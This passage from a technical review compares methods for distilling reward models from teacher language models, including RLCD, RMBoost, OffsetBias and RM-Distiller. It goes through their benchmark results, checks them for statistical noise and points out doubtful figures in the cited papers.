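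RLCD gives up difficult pairs in return for more reliable labels. In one example, a user wants to ruin someone's reputation. Two answers sampled from the same ordinary prompt both helped the user, yet the labelling model preferred one with a probability of 0.58. With contrasting prompts, one answer warned against the plan and the other encouraged it, so the label was clearly right.

Yang and colleagues compared RLCD with ordinary labelling by a language model (RLAIF). The table shows each reward model's accuracy on 2,000 human-labelled examples. The 7B and 30B models are LLaMA models that had not been trained to follow instructions.

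| Model that produced the data | Method | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | RLAIF | 35.6 | 60.6 |
| 7B | RLCD | 52.4 | 64.4 |
| 30B | RLAIF | 45.7 | 66.2 |
| 30B | RLCD | 55.9 | 66.7 |

RLCD's clearest advantage over RLAIF is on harmlessness, but only because RLAIF did worse than guessing there. RLCD scored 52.4%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. On helpfulness, its lead shrinks from 3.8 points with the smaller model to 0.5 with the larger one, a gap that chance could easily explain.

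A second experiment suggests why. Yang and colleagues had the model relabel each pair of RLCD answers by comparing them. They then trained one policy on the original labels and another on the new ones, and had GPT-4 compare the policies' answers. With the 7B model's data, GPT-4 preferred the original RLCD policy 86% of the time on both harmlessness and helpfulness. With the 30B model's data, this fell to 55% on harmlessness and 47% on helpfulness. The smaller model could write a bad answer on request but couldn't reliably recognise one, while the larger model could do both. Today's teachers are much better at labelling than either, so RLCD offers less benefit with them.

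The prompts also don't guarantee that the labels are right. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) points out that a model may misunderstand the instruction or happen to write a good answer to the negative prompt. Its method therefore adds a step in which the model evaluates the answers.

### Editing an answer to be better or worse

RMBoost also fixes the label in advance, but the teacher sees the first answer while it writes the second. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *RMBoost*, use these steps:

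1. The teacher answers a prompt.
2. The developer decides whether the second answer should be better or worse than the first.
3. The teacher reads the first answer, picks a few aspects from a list and rewrites the answer to be better or worse on them. For question answering, the list covers relevance and coherence, factual accuracy, and completeness.
4. As an optional check, a language model compares the two answers, and the developer drops the pair if the verdict doesn't match the intended label.

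For the cat question, the teacher might pick factual accuracy and change "superposition" to "entanglement". When Shen and colleagues replaced the named aspects with a general request for a good or bad response, accuracy fell by 1.6 to 4.3 points on their three datasets.

They justify the method with a re-weighting factor, which measures how synthetic training data differs from ideal data. In the ideal data, a model writes both answers in the ordinary way and people label them. For each possible example,

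factor = probability in the synthetic data / probability in the ideal data

Training on the synthetic data is equivalent to training on the ideal data with each example's loss multiplied by this factor. If the factor is always 1, the synthetic data causes no distortion.

With ordinary labelling, wrong labels cause the distortion. Suppose people would choose the "superposition" answer 98% of the time, and the teacher reverses 20% of their labels. The wrong label then appears with probability 0.98 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.8, or about 21%, instead of 2%. Its factor is 10.6, while the factor for the right label is only 0.80. Labelling mistakes therefore distort training most when people's preference is clearest.

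In RMBoost, the distortion comes mainly from the second answer, because the teacher writes it under unusual instructions. If a certain wrong answer appears in 3% of edits but only 1% of ordinary answers, the ratio contributes a factor of 3. In RLCD, the teacher writes both answers under unusual instructions, so the factor is the product of two such ratios. Shen and colleagues estimated the factors for both methods and found that RMBoost's median was closer to 1.

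This argument works only if the teacher's edits have the intended effect. The full formula also divides by the probability that people would agree with the label. Shen and colleagues cancel this term because a developer can swap the order of the answers to make "first is better" and "second is better" equally common. But swapping doesn't fix a pair in which the supposedly worse answer is better. The probability of agreement is close to zero for that pair, so dividing by it produces a very large factor, just as it does for an ordinary labelling mistake.

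Having the teacher write the pairs can fail in two ways. A teacher that can't answer a physics question correctly may "improve" a wrong answer by adding a confident sentence, which trains the student to reward confidence. The edits may also be correct but unlike anything the policy would write. A student trained only on deliberate mistakes may then fail to detect the mistakes the policy makes naturally.

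The optional check suggests that the first problem is fairly common. It rejected about 25% of RMBoost's pairs but fewer than 5% of RLCD's, perhaps because an edit that changes several aspects is harder to judge. Many of the rejected labels may still have been right, since skipping the check lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

### How much RMBoost improved accuracy

Shen and colleagues tested RMBoost on three datasets: QA Feedback (answers based on Wikipedia passages), UltraFeedback (general requests) and TLDR (summaries of Reddit posts). Google's PaLM 2-L wrote the synthetic data. The table gives the accuracy of three of the four students on test pairs from the same dataset.

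| Student and dataset | Original data | RLAIF only | RLCD only | RMBoost only | Original + RLCD | Original + RMBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini-Nano-1** | | | | | | |
| QA Feedback | 63.67 | 56.25 | 60.16 | 61.33 | 64.06 | 67.97 |
| UltraFeedback | 79.69 | 62.89 | 73.44 | 74.61 | 88.67 | 90.23 |
| TLDR | 74.61 | 68.75 | 70.70 | 71.48 | 76.56 | 77.34 |
| **Gemini-Nano-2** | | | | | | |
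| QA Feedback | 67.58 | 59.38 | 61.33 | 60.55 | 66.80 | 68.36 |
| UltraFeedback | 92.97 | 75.00 | 79.69 | 79.30 | 93.75 | 94.14 |
| TLDR | 80.47 | 71.48 | 73.83 | 73.44 | 81.26 | 82.81 |
| **PaLM 2-XXS** | | | | | | |
| QA Feedback | 70.31 | 57.81 | 60.94 | 64.06 | 70.31 | 75.00 |
| UltraFeedback | 90.63 | 75.26 | 78.13 | 78.13 | 93.75 | 93.75 |
| TLDR | 71.48 | 63.28 | 67.67 | 66.80 | 72.27 | 72.66 |

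RMBoost's data always beat RLAIF's, by 4.4 points on average, so writing pairs with a planned difference worked better here than labelling ordinary pairs. RMBoost's data never replaced the original data, but adding it helped in all nine rows.

RMBoost's advantage over RLCD is much less certain. With synthetic data alone, each method wins four comparisons and they tie in one. When the synthetic data is combined with the original data, RMBoost leads by 1.6 points on average. With the fourth student, Gemma 2B, it leads by up to 1.2 points.

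Almost all the scores in the table are multiples of 1/256, which suggests that each test used only 256 pairs, although the full test sets have between 1,272 and 83,629. With 256 pairs, chance can move a score by 2 or 3 points, which is more than most of the differences between RMBoost and RLCD. RMBoost also compared less well with other distillation methods when Zhou and colleagues retrained it.

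RMBoost uses about 30% more tokens than RLCD because the teacher's prompt for the second answer includes the first. A developer who already has good answers can save a call by using them as the chosen ones and asking the teacher only for worse versions. This variant beat standard RMBoost on two of the three datasets. Adding more synthetic data can lower accuracy, as it did in a pilot study on QA Feedback that mixed seven parts of synthetic data with one part of original data.

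The test pairs also can't show whether RMBoost reduces a bias towards length. Its chosen answers tend to be longer than its rejected ones, and its length ratios are closer than RLCD's to those in the original data. Shen and colleagues count this as a strength, and it probably helps on test pairs from the same dataset. But if the original data is biased towards longer answers, matching its ratios closely preserves that bias.

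### Deliberately flawed answers

OffsetBias takes the opposite approach and writes rejected answers that look better than the chosen ones. Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, first looked for mistakes that language-model judges make repeatedly. They identified six biases, towards answers that

- are longer
- contain specific details, such as numbers and citations
- invent missing material, for example by summarising a text that the user forgot to include
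- continue a text instead of following the instruction about it
- respond to a question inside the text instead of the user's actual request
- repeat familiar knowledge, such as the usual form of a saying, when the user asked for something else.

They tried asking GPT-4 for wrong answers with a particular bias, but found it hard to get answers of the right difficulty. Asking for particular kinds of errors worked better, and they used two methods to do it.

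In the first method, GPT-4 writes a new instruction that resembles the original but asks for something different. A weaker model answers the original instruction, and GPT-4 answers the new one. GPT-4's answer is usually more detailed, but it answers the wrong question, so it becomes the rejected answer and the weaker model's becomes the chosen one. In the second method, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus writes an answer with a deliberate flaw, such as a wrong fact or a missing part. This becomes the rejected answer, and an existing reference answer becomes the chosen one.

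Park and colleagues then removed the pairs that two other models both judged correctly, since these were too easy. This filter and checks on answer quality removed about 60% of the pairs, leaving 8,504. To test the remaining pairs, they trained a reward model on a mixture of these and older preference data, then merged its weights with those of an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model.

| | Before | After |
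|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average | 85.8 | 89.8 |
| Chat | 99.4 | 97.2 |
| Chat Hard | 65.1 | 80.7 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 89.0 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 90.6 |
| EvalBiasBench, total | 71.3 | 77.5 |
| Length bias | 41.2 | 82.4 |
| Familiar-knowledge bias | 91.7 | 58.3 |

Most of the gain on RewardBench comes from its Chat Hard section, which takes most of its items from LLMBar. LLMBar is a test set that includes wrong answers made with the same altered-instruction method, so the training pairs resemble part of the test. In a separate experiment with a generative judge, removing the altered-instruction pairs from the training data lowered the judge's LLMBar accuracy from 81.4% to 67.2% but barely changed its accuracy on two other benchmarks. Removing the pairs with planned flaws lowered accuracy on all three by 3 to 5 points, so their benefit seems more general.

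EvalBiasBench, which Park and colleagues built to test the six biases, has only 80 different items, and the overall gain is five more correct answers. The score on length still improved substantially, from 7 of 17 to 14 of 17, but familiar knowledge scores fell from 11 of 12 to 7 of 12.

The improvement on length fits the formula at the start of this section, because a longer rejected answer lowers the weight on length. With enough such pairs, the weight would become negative and the student would prefer short answers. The student could also learn to score answers lower for resembling GPT-4's, since GPT-4 wrote 88% of the rejected answers. Park and colleagues warn that their data introduces biases in the opposite direction and recommend using it only to supplement other preference data.

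*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) proposes another way to counter these shortcuts. It also has a language model improve or damage answers on one attribute at a time, but adds pairs labelled as ties. It makes some ties by taking two answers to one question and attaching both to an unrelated question. Neither response addresses the new question, so the student should learn not to prefer the longer or more polished one. Unlike OffsetBias, this method doesn't teach the student that length is bad.

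### Correcting a rejected answer

RM-Distiller uses a method called contrastive refinement, in which the teacher corrects a mistake made by another model. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a user asks how to get the last element of a Python list named `L`. The other model's answer recommends `L[0]`, which returns the first element. The teacher changes this to `L[-1]` and leaves the rest of the sentence as it was. The corrected version becomes the chosen answer and is paired with the original as the rejected one.

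The teacher makes the correction in three steps.

1. It writes its own answer to the prompt.
2. It compares the rejected answer with its own and explains what is wrong and how to fix it.
3. It edits the rejected answer to match the quality of its own, while changing as little as possible.

The teacher's own answer in the Python example explains negative indexing in different words, so pairing it directly with the rejected answer would also have taught the student something about the teacher's style. With the minimal edit, the student has almost nothing to learn except the index.

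Keeping real mistakes should also make the rejected answers more like those the student will encounter during reinforcement learning. However, the method depends on the teacher's accuracy. If the teacher treats Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of entanglement, it may "correct" a right answer and train the student on the wrong physics.

Zhou and colleagues add the corrected pairs to the original ones. The table shows the effect on a student that already uses margin regression.

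| Teacher | Corrected pairs | RewardBench | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, normal | RM-Bench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no | 72.7 | 90.9 | 61.9 | 19.0 |
| GPT-4o | yes | 76.8 | 79.8 | 61.8 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | no | 75.7 | 89.6 | 63.4 | 25.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | yes | 78.7 | 88.8 | 65.4 | 30.3 |

The GPT-4o results on RM-Bench are good evidence that these pairs reduce the bias towards elaborate answers. The accuracy gap between easy and hard cases falls from 72 points to 45. Accuracy stays the same on normal cases, where the two answers match in style, so the student became less biased without getting better at recognising correct content. With Qwen3-14B, the gap narrows by only 6 points, but accuracy on normal cases rises by 2.

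The bias remains strong in both students, which still score well below 50% on hard cases. The finished RM-Distiller students also get only 3 and 5 of the 17 length items in EvalBiasBench right, compared with 1 and 2 for students trained with the plain loss. The formula would predict this, since a student learns little about length from corrected pairs of nearly equal length and can still learn to prefer longer answers from the original pairs, which remain in the training data. Adding some pairs with long, wrong answers, as in OffsetBias, might help, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test this combination.

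Adding the corrected pairs also gives the student up to twice as much training data, so the gains may not come entirely from the small differences. The basic pipeline needs one teacher call per prompt, while RM-Distiller needs about four: one to score the original pair, one to write the teacher's answer, one to make the correction and one to score it.

### Scoring nearly identical answers

The small differences that make corrected pairs useful also make them hard to score. A teacher often gives two almost identically worded answers equal scores or scores one point apart. This is a problem for margin regression, which trains the student to reproduce the gap between the teacher's scores. If the teacher gives both Python answers a 6, the loss is lowest when the student scores `L[0]` and `L[-1]` equally.

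Zhou and colleagues address this with self-calibrated scoring. The teacher receives its earlier explanation of the mistake, the corrected answer and its original score for the rejected answer. It then scores the corrected answer on the same scale. If the `L[0]` answer scored 3, the teacher might give the `L[-1]` answer a 9, for a margin of 6.

The researchers compared this with ordinary scoring, in which the teacher sees the two answers without the old score or the explanation. The teacher was Qwen3-14B.

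| | RewardBench | Chat Hard | Reasoning | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No corrected pairs | 75.7 | 45.0 | 86.0 | 59.5 |
| Corrected pairs, ordinary scoring | 75.8 | 43.6 | 88.9 | 60.7 |
| Corrected pairs, self-calibrated scoring | 78.7 | 54.8 | 85.4 | 61.5 |

With ordinary scoring, the corrected pairs raised the RewardBench average by only 0.1 points. Self-calibrated scoring added another 2.9, mostly from an 11-point rise on Chat Hard, although Reasoning fell by 3.5. On RM-Bench, the pairs added 1.2 points and self-calibrated scoring another 0.8. The experiment doesn't show whether the old score or the explanation helped more, because Zhou and colleagues removed both together.

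The new scores are not an independent check on the correction. The teacher has just explained why its edit is an improvement, which could bias it toward scoring the edited answer higher, even if the edit is wrong. RMBoost's optional check is safer in this respect because the model comparing the answers isn't told which one was meant to be better.

### Filtering by score margin

RM-Distiller keeps a corrected pair only if the teacher changed the answer and the score margin is above a threshold. Zhou and colleagues tested thresholds from 0 to 4 with Qwen3-14B. Because the scores are whole numbers, a threshold of 3 keeps only pairs whose scores are at least 4 points apart.

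| Threshold | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 79.2 | 79.0 | 79.9 | 80.2 | 79.9 |

They chose 3, but the differences in score are too small to show which value is best. All five scores lie within 1.2 points, and the limited number of test items alone can move a RewardBench average by about 0.8 points. As with the loss weights, each setting has only one result.

The score for threshold 0 may also be a mistake. The four section scores in that row average 76.9, not the printed 79.2, while the printed averages in the other rows match their section scores. If 76.9 is correct, removing the pairs with a one-point margin raises the average score by about 2 points, and raising the threshold beyond that still makes little difference.

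A high threshold also works against the purpose of contrastive refinement because it removes corrections the teacher rates as minor, including some of the subtle differences the student is supposed to learn. It keeps wrong corrections if the teacher is confident in them.

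## Accuracy when the methods are trained on the same data

CLoud's gain of 4.65 points on RewardBench and RMBoost's gain of 4.3 points on QA Feedback can't be used to rank the two methods, because the studies used different students, teachers and preference pairs. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained the same student model with each of seven existing methods and their own, RM-Distiller, using the same 10,000 prompts each time. No other published study seems to compare so many of these methods on shared data, and no independent group appears to have repeated the experiment or published a reply.

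The prompts are a random sample from Skywork-Preference-v0.2, a public set of preference pairs. In the unlabelled setting, the researchers discarded the dataset's answers and labels and built new pairs with the basic pipeline. A developer who has only prompts would be in the same position. In the labelled setting, they kept the original answers and labels but dropped the pairs on which the teacher disagreed with the label.

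The student, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, was trained for one pass through the data, with at most 1,024 tokens per example. The teachers, GPT-4o and Qwen3-14B, scored the answers without writing an analysis first. They were prompted to give only two numbers, and Qwen3-14B ran with its reasoning mode off.

### Results from prompts alone

Of the existing methods, margin Bradley-Terry, LSAM and SteerLM use the teacher's scores; SynRM and CLoud use critiques; and RMBoost uses rewritten answers. The RM-Bench columns give the mean of the easy, normal and hard scores.

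| | RewardBench, GPT-4o | RewardBench, Qwen3-14B | RM-Bench, GPT-4o | RM-Bench, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 70.3 | 71.8 | 55.9 | 56.7 |
| Margin Bradley-Terry | 70.4 | 72.8 | 56.3 | 60.2 |
| LSAM | 71.6 | 72.5 | 56.8 | 57.9 |
| SteerLM | 74.5 | 74.0 | 55.7 | 58.0 |
| SynRM | 75.4 | 78.0 | 60.8 | 59.8 |
| CLoud | 64.2 | 68.1 | 55.1 | 55.5 |
| RMBoost | 67.3 | 75.2 | 52.9 | 57.0 |
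| RM-Distiller | 79.5 | 80.2 | 61.1 | 62.7 |
| Teacher used as a judge | 82.4 | 83.9 | 67.6 | 69.8 |

RM-Distiller is the best student in every column. On RewardBench it beats the plain loss by 9.2 points with GPT-4o and 8.4 with Qwen3-14B, and the runner-up, SynRM, by 4.1 and 2.2. CLoud comes last on RewardBench with both teachers. The other methods have closer scores, and their order depends on the teacher and the benchmark. For example, RMBoost is 3.0 points below the plain loss with GPT-4o but 3.4 above it with Qwen3-14B.

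On RM-Bench with GPT-4o, RM-Distiller beats SynRM by less than half a point overall. SynRM is ahead by 4.6 points on easy cases and 1.4 on normal ones, while RM-Distiller is ahead by 7.1 on hard ones. The two answers in a normal case match in style, so SynRM seems at least as good at recognising correct content, and RM-Distiller is less affected by polished style. But SynRM is given the teacher's critique of every test answer and RM-Distiller is not, so matching SynRM is arguably RM-Distiller's most impressive result in the table.

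On RewardBench, RM-Distiller also closes 76% of the accuracy gap between the plain student and its teacher when the teacher is GPT-4o, and 69% when it is Qwen3-14B. On RM-Bench it closes less than half of the gap with either teacher, so the student picks up less of the teacher's ability to spot small errors.

Seven of the eight methods scored higher on RewardBench with Qwen3-14B as the teacher than with GPT-4o. Qwen3-14B was also slightly more accurate as a judge and comes from the same model family as the student.

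All of these students are weak by current standards. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports RewardBench scores of 85.2 for a reward model with 0.6 billion parameters and 93.4 for one with 4 billion. It trained its models on SynPref-40M, a collection of about 40 million preference pairs. A method that adds nine points to a student at 70 may add much less to one already above 90.

### How far chance can move a RewardBench score

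Zhou and colleagues call RM-Distiller's lead significant, but they report one result per method and no error bars. Part of the uncertainty comes from the limited number of test items, and that part is easy to estimate. A student with accuracy *p* on a section of *n* items has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

on that section. The four sections have 358, 456, 740 and 1,431 items. Lambert and colleagues give mathematics and code equal weight within Reasoning, although it has 447 mathematics items and 984 code items, which makes that section a little noisier than its size suggests. The table shows the calculation for RM-Distiller with GPT-4o.

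| Section | Items | Accuracy | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 95.5 | 1.1 |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 51.1 | 2.3 |
| Safety | 740 | 84.1 | 1.3 |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | 87.4 | 0.9 |

The standard error of the average is a quarter of the square root of the sum of the four categories' squared standard errors, or about 0.8 points. More than half of the variance comes from Chat Hard. If two such students are treated as independent, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so a lead has to exceed about 2.2 points to fall outside the 95% range.

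RM-Distiller's leads over the plain loss are about four times that threshold, so chance variation in the test items can't explain them. Its lead over SynRM is clear with GPT-4o and borderline with Qwen3-14B. The differences between the plain loss, margin Bradley-Terry and LSAM, at 0.1 to 1.3 points, are too small by themselves to show that one is more accurate than another.

The threshold is probably somewhat too strict, because all the students are tested on the same items and some of the chance variation cancels out when they are compared. However, it does not account for variation between training runs. A second run with the same method would shuffle the data differently and start from a different random scoring layer, and its accuracy could easily differ by a point or two. Without repeated runs, the size of this effect here is unknown.

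### Results with existing pairs and labels

Zhou and colleagues report that RM-Distiller also leads in the labelled setting. The table shows the scores with GPT-4o as the teacher.

| | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | RewardBench | RM-Bench, hard | RM-Bench, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 77.4 | 71.3 | 86.5 | 60.0 | 73.8 | 43.2 | 63.2 |
| Margin Bradley-Terry | 88.6 | 70.8 | 87.3 | 67.8 | 78.6 | 48.2 | 65.1 |
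| LSAM | 89.4 | 66.5 | 88.1 | 63.8 | 77.0 | 36.7 | 61.9 |
| SteerLM | 91.6 | 65.4 | 80.4 | 63.5 | 75.2 | 37.4 | 62.9 |
| SynRM | 81.0 | 82.5 | 86.9 | 78.6 | 82.2 | 40.3 | 62.4 |
| CLoud | 69.3 | 66.0 | 72.6 | 66.9 | 68.7 | 45.4 | 56.9 |
| RMBoost | 85.8 | 73.7 | 86.6 | 74.9 | 80.3 | 38.8 | 59.0 |
| RM-Distiller | 92.7 | 64.3 | 90.7 | 86.9 | 83.6 | 42.0 | 66.0 |

The most striking change is in the plain baseline, which scored 13.6% on RM-Bench's hard cases with GPT-4o's labels on newly written answers and scores 43.2% with the original answers and labels. Its RM-Bench average rises from 55.9 to 63.2, higher than RM-Distiller reached from prompts alone with either teacher. So for resisting polished but wrong answers, training with the simplest loss on good pairs helped more than applying the most elaborate method to poor ones. But while Chat Hard rises from 37.7% to 71.3%, Reasoning falls from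 81.0% to 60.0%, and Zhou and colleagues don't explain the drop.

RM-Distiller's lead is less certain here. It beats SynRM by 1.4 points on RewardBench, a difference that could be due to chance. It also has the lowest Chat Hard score of all eight methods, 18 points below SynRM's, and makes up for this mainly by scoring 11.7 points higher than SynRM on Chat and 8.3 points higher on Reasoning.

RM-Distiller leads margin Bradley-Terry by 0.9 points on RM-Bench overall, but trails it by 6.2 points on the hard cases, where even the plain loss does slightly better than RM-Distiller. With Qwen3-14B's scores, margin Bradley-Terry averages 66.0, the same as RM-Distiller with GPT-4o. A developer who already has good pairs and cares mostly about length and formatting would therefore gain little from RM-Distiller's extra teacher calls.

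Which method comes second also depends on the teacher. With Qwen3-14B as the teacher, SynRM drops to 79.7 on RewardBench, behind RMBoost (81.7) and about level with margin Bradley-Terry (79.9).

Filtering the training pairs, rather than the margin, may account for much of Margin Bradley-Terry's 4.8-point lead over the plain loss. The results list no teacher for the plain loss in this setting, so that student presumably trained on all the original pairs, including those the teacher would have filtered out. The margin added nothing in the matched comparison on human data, and only 0.1 and 1.0 points when the methods started from prompts alone and both losses used the same pairs.

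### Two rows with doubtful figures

With Qwen3-14B, RMBoost's RM-Bench scores are 84.8 on easy cases, 60.3 on normal ones and 25.9 on hard ones in both the labelled and unlabelled settings, although its RewardBench scores differ between the two. On hard cases, every other method scored at least 9.8 points higher in the labelled setting than in the unlabelled one, and RMBoost itself gained 21.2 points with GPT-4o. The identical scores may be a copying error, in which case RMBoost's real scores in the labelled setting are probably higher. The latest version of the paper still includes them without an explanation.

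The other row is for Eurus-RM-7B, an existing reward model included as a reference point. Zhou and colleagues give it a RewardBench average of 81.6, but its four section scores average 82.8. The lower figure matches Lambert and colleagues' published overall score for Eurus, which also includes the older preference datasets at half weight. If the four-section average is used for both models, RM-Distiller's lead over Eurus in the labelled setting is 0.8 points instead of 2.0.

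Zhou and colleagues also claim that RM-Distiller beats several strong outside models. From prompts alone, however, it scores below Eurus on RewardBench, below Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct used as judges, and below a 3-billion-parameter version of GRAM, which scores 83.6. Its one clear win on RewardBench is over JudgeLRM-7B, a generative judge that scores 75.2.

### Why CLoud falls below the plain loss

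CLoud scores below the plain loss on both benchmarks, in both settings and with both teachers. On RewardBench, the gap is 1.9 to 6.1 points. Ankner and colleagues, however, found clear gains with students of 8 and 70 billion parameters.

The student's size is one possible explanation for the loss. A model with 3 billion parameters has to find the mistakes by itself, and a wrong critique can mislead its scoring layer. The gain in the original study grew with model size, which fits this explanation. But it grew by only 1.2 points from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters, which gives little reason to expect a six-point loss at 3 billion.

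Starting from an instruction-following model could also have reduced the benefit, since CLoud's original students were base models. But Yu and colleagues trained Critic-RM from an instruction-following Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and it still beat standard reward models. So this kind of starting model doesn't rule out a benefit, at least for a large student.

The amount of data and tuning differed too. The CLoud student also has to learn to write critiques, and 10,000 prompts may not be enough for a small model. Ankner and colleagues used equal numbers of prompts from UltraFeedback and UltraInteract, the smaller of which has about 64,000. They also searched over the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the weight on the critique loss, and trained each model with two random seeds. Zhou and colleagues describe no such search for CLoud.

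Truncation at the 1,024-token limit can be the main cause only if the student writes much longer critiques than the teacher does. The prompt, answer and critique must fit within that limit together, so if a prompt and answer take up 950 tokens, most of the critique gets cut off. But SynRM's critiques come from the same instruction and face the same limit, and SynRM beats the plain loss on RewardBench in all four comparisons.

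A missing training step seems a more likely explanation. Zhou and colleagues describe their version of CLoud as fine-tuning the student on the teacher's critiques and then adding the scoring layer. They don't mention having the student write new critiques in between to replace the teacher's. When Ankner and colleagues skipped that step, their 8-billion-parameter student scored 0.95 points below the plain model, and a student that writes worse critiques would probably fall further behind.

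SynRM's results fit this account. Its scoring layer also learns from the teacher's critiques, but it still receives them at test time, and it scores 10 to 11 points higher than CLoud from prompts alone. If Zhou and colleagues did leave out the step, they tested a version of CLoud that its inventors had already found not to work at small scale, and CLoud's last place would be very weak evidence about the method as published.

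### What each part of RM-Distiller adds

Zhou and colleagues also built up their method from the plain loss, one part at a time.

| | RewardBench, GPT-4o | RewardBench, Qwen3-14B | RM-Bench, GPT-4o | RM-Bench, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 70.3 | 71.8 | 55.9 | 56.7 |
| Margin regression instead | 72.7 | 75.7 | 57.3 | 59.5 |
| With corrected pairs added | 76.8 | 78.7 | 58.8 | 61.5 |
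| With the teacher's text added | 79.5 | 80.2 | 61.1 | 62.7 |

Every step raises every score, but each gain shows only what a part adds to the parts already in place, not what it does alone. The table covers four of the eight possible combinations of the three parts. For example, nobody has tested the plain loss with the teacher's text, although a developer might well want to start there.

The order in which the components are added could easily change how much each appears to contribute. For example, if margin regression and the teacher's text both help by limiting overfitting, either might add three points alone but the two together only four. Whichever was added first would then appear to be worth three points, and the second only one point. Even with the order fixed, the results vary between teachers. On RewardBench, the corrected pairs add the most with GPT-4o (4.1 points), while margin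 regression adds the most with Qwen3-14B (3.9 points).

The second row allows a more direct comparison because margin regression at that stage uses the same pairs and teacher scores as the other losses. The next table averages the results for each loss over the two teachers.

| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 71.1 | 56.3 |
| Margin Bradley-Terry | 71.6 | 58.3 |
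| LSAM | 72.1 | 57.4 |
| SteerLM | 74.3 | 56.8 |
| Margin regression | 74.2 | 58.4 |

The two regression losses are about three points better than the plain loss on RewardBench and about equal to each other. SteerLM is ahead by 1.8 points with GPT-4o and behind by 1.7 with Qwen3-14B. Margin regression is only 1.6 points better on RM-Bench. So training on the size of the teacher's scores probably helps, but there is no strong evidence that matching score differences is better than matching the scores themselves. Most of RM-Distiller's lead over SteerLM comes from the corrected pairs and the teacher's text, the parts that require extra teacher calls.

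### Training on 1,000 prompts

Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with a tenth of the prompts, in the unlabelled setting.

| | RewardBench, 1,000 prompts | RewardBench, 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry, GPT-4o | 50.3 | 70.3 |
| RM-Distiller, GPT-4o | 76.1 | 79.5 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry, Qwen3-14B | 64.6 | 71.8 |
| RM-Distiller, Qwen3-14B | 76.4 | 80.2 |

RM-Distiller loses less than four points and still beats the plain loss trained on ten times as many prompts. It also uses fewer teacher calls, around 4,000 (about four per prompt) compared with 10,000 for the larger plain baseline, although many of its calls produce whole answers instead of two numbers.

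The plain baseline at 1,000 prompts is a poor basis for comparison, however, because with GPT-4o's labels it does no better than guessing. The plain student may not have trained for long enough. The students train on batches of 16 pairs, so a single pass through 1,000 pairs gives about 63 updates, and the scoring layer starts untrained. RM-Distiller's corrected pairs can double the number of updates. A few more passes through the same pairs would have tested this explanation with little extra compute.

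The 14-point gap between the two plain students is also suspicious, because the same two teachers produce students only 1.5 points apart at 10,000 prompts. The gap may mean that single runs on so little data vary a lot.

### Tests of bias and of following instructions

Two other benchmarks test whether the students rely on shortcuts. EvalBiasBench contains pairs built around the six biases that the OffsetBias study identified, and IFBench tests whether an answer meets the detailed constraints in an instruction.

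| | EvalBiasBench, GPT-4o | EvalBiasBench, Qwen3-14B | IFBench, GPT-4o | IFBench, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 30.0 | 47.5 | 50.2 | 52.5 |
| RM-Distiller | 57.5 | 63.8 | 57.9 | 57.7 |
| Teacher used as a judge | 70.0 | 75.0 | 50.8 | 54.2 |

The plain student trained on GPT-4o's labels gets 24 of EvalBiasBench's 80 items right (30%), where guessing would get about 40. Before any training, the same 3-billion-parameter model scored 44.4% as a judge, so learning from GPT-4o's labels made it more biased. RM-Distiller gets 46 items right (57.5%), which is much better than the plain student but not clearly better than guessing, because a score near 50% on 80 items has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points.

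The gains are also uneven. With Qwen3-14B, RM-Distiller raises the score on answers padded with specific details from 3 of 14 to 10 of 14. On familiar knowledge, where the wrong answer repeats a well-known fact or saying that the user didn't ask for, the score falls from 9 of 12 to 6 of 12. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the student has learned to judge meaning instead of surface patterns, but 80 items are too few to support that.

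On IFBench, both RM-Distiller students beat their teachers, by 7.1 points with GPT-4o as the teacher and 3.5 with Qwen3-14B. This can happen because the teacher explains each mistake before correcting it, which puts more careful work into the corrected pairs than into a quick verdict. A teacher allowed to reason in writing before judging might still score higher than its student.

### Adapting to Arabic

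A developer may also need a reward model for a language or subject that general models cover poorly. Zhou and colleagues tested this case with 10,000 instructions from an Arabic preference dataset and Qwen3-14B as the teacher. The test set has 1,000 items from the same dataset, which GPT-5 filtered to make the labels more reliable. They compared the students with five general reward models, each trained on between 70,000 and 40 million examples.

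| | Training examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry, 3B | 10,000 | 72.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-8B-v0.2 | 80,000 | 75.9 |
| URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 100,000 | 76.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B | 40,000,000 | 81.3 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B | 70,000 | 83.2 |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM-RB2 | 350,000 | 83.2 |
| RM-Distiller, 3B | 10,000 | 85.4 |

RM-Distiller's lead of 13.2 points over the plain loss is far larger than chance would explain and is consistent with the main results. Its lead over the two best general models is 2.2 points, which is less than the roughly 3 points needed to distinguish two scores at this level from chance with 1,000 items. RM-Distiller also had the advantage of training on instructions from the same dataset as the test.

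Two of the five general reward models score close enough to a student trained specifically for this dataset that the difference could be due to chance, and all five beat the plain student that had the same Arabic instructions. Zhou and colleagues still conclude that general reward models struggle in specialised domains. The experiment is better evidence that RM-Distiller works with a small model and modest data, since it matches the best of the five with fewer than half the parameters.

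## Results when a policy is trained on the distilled reward

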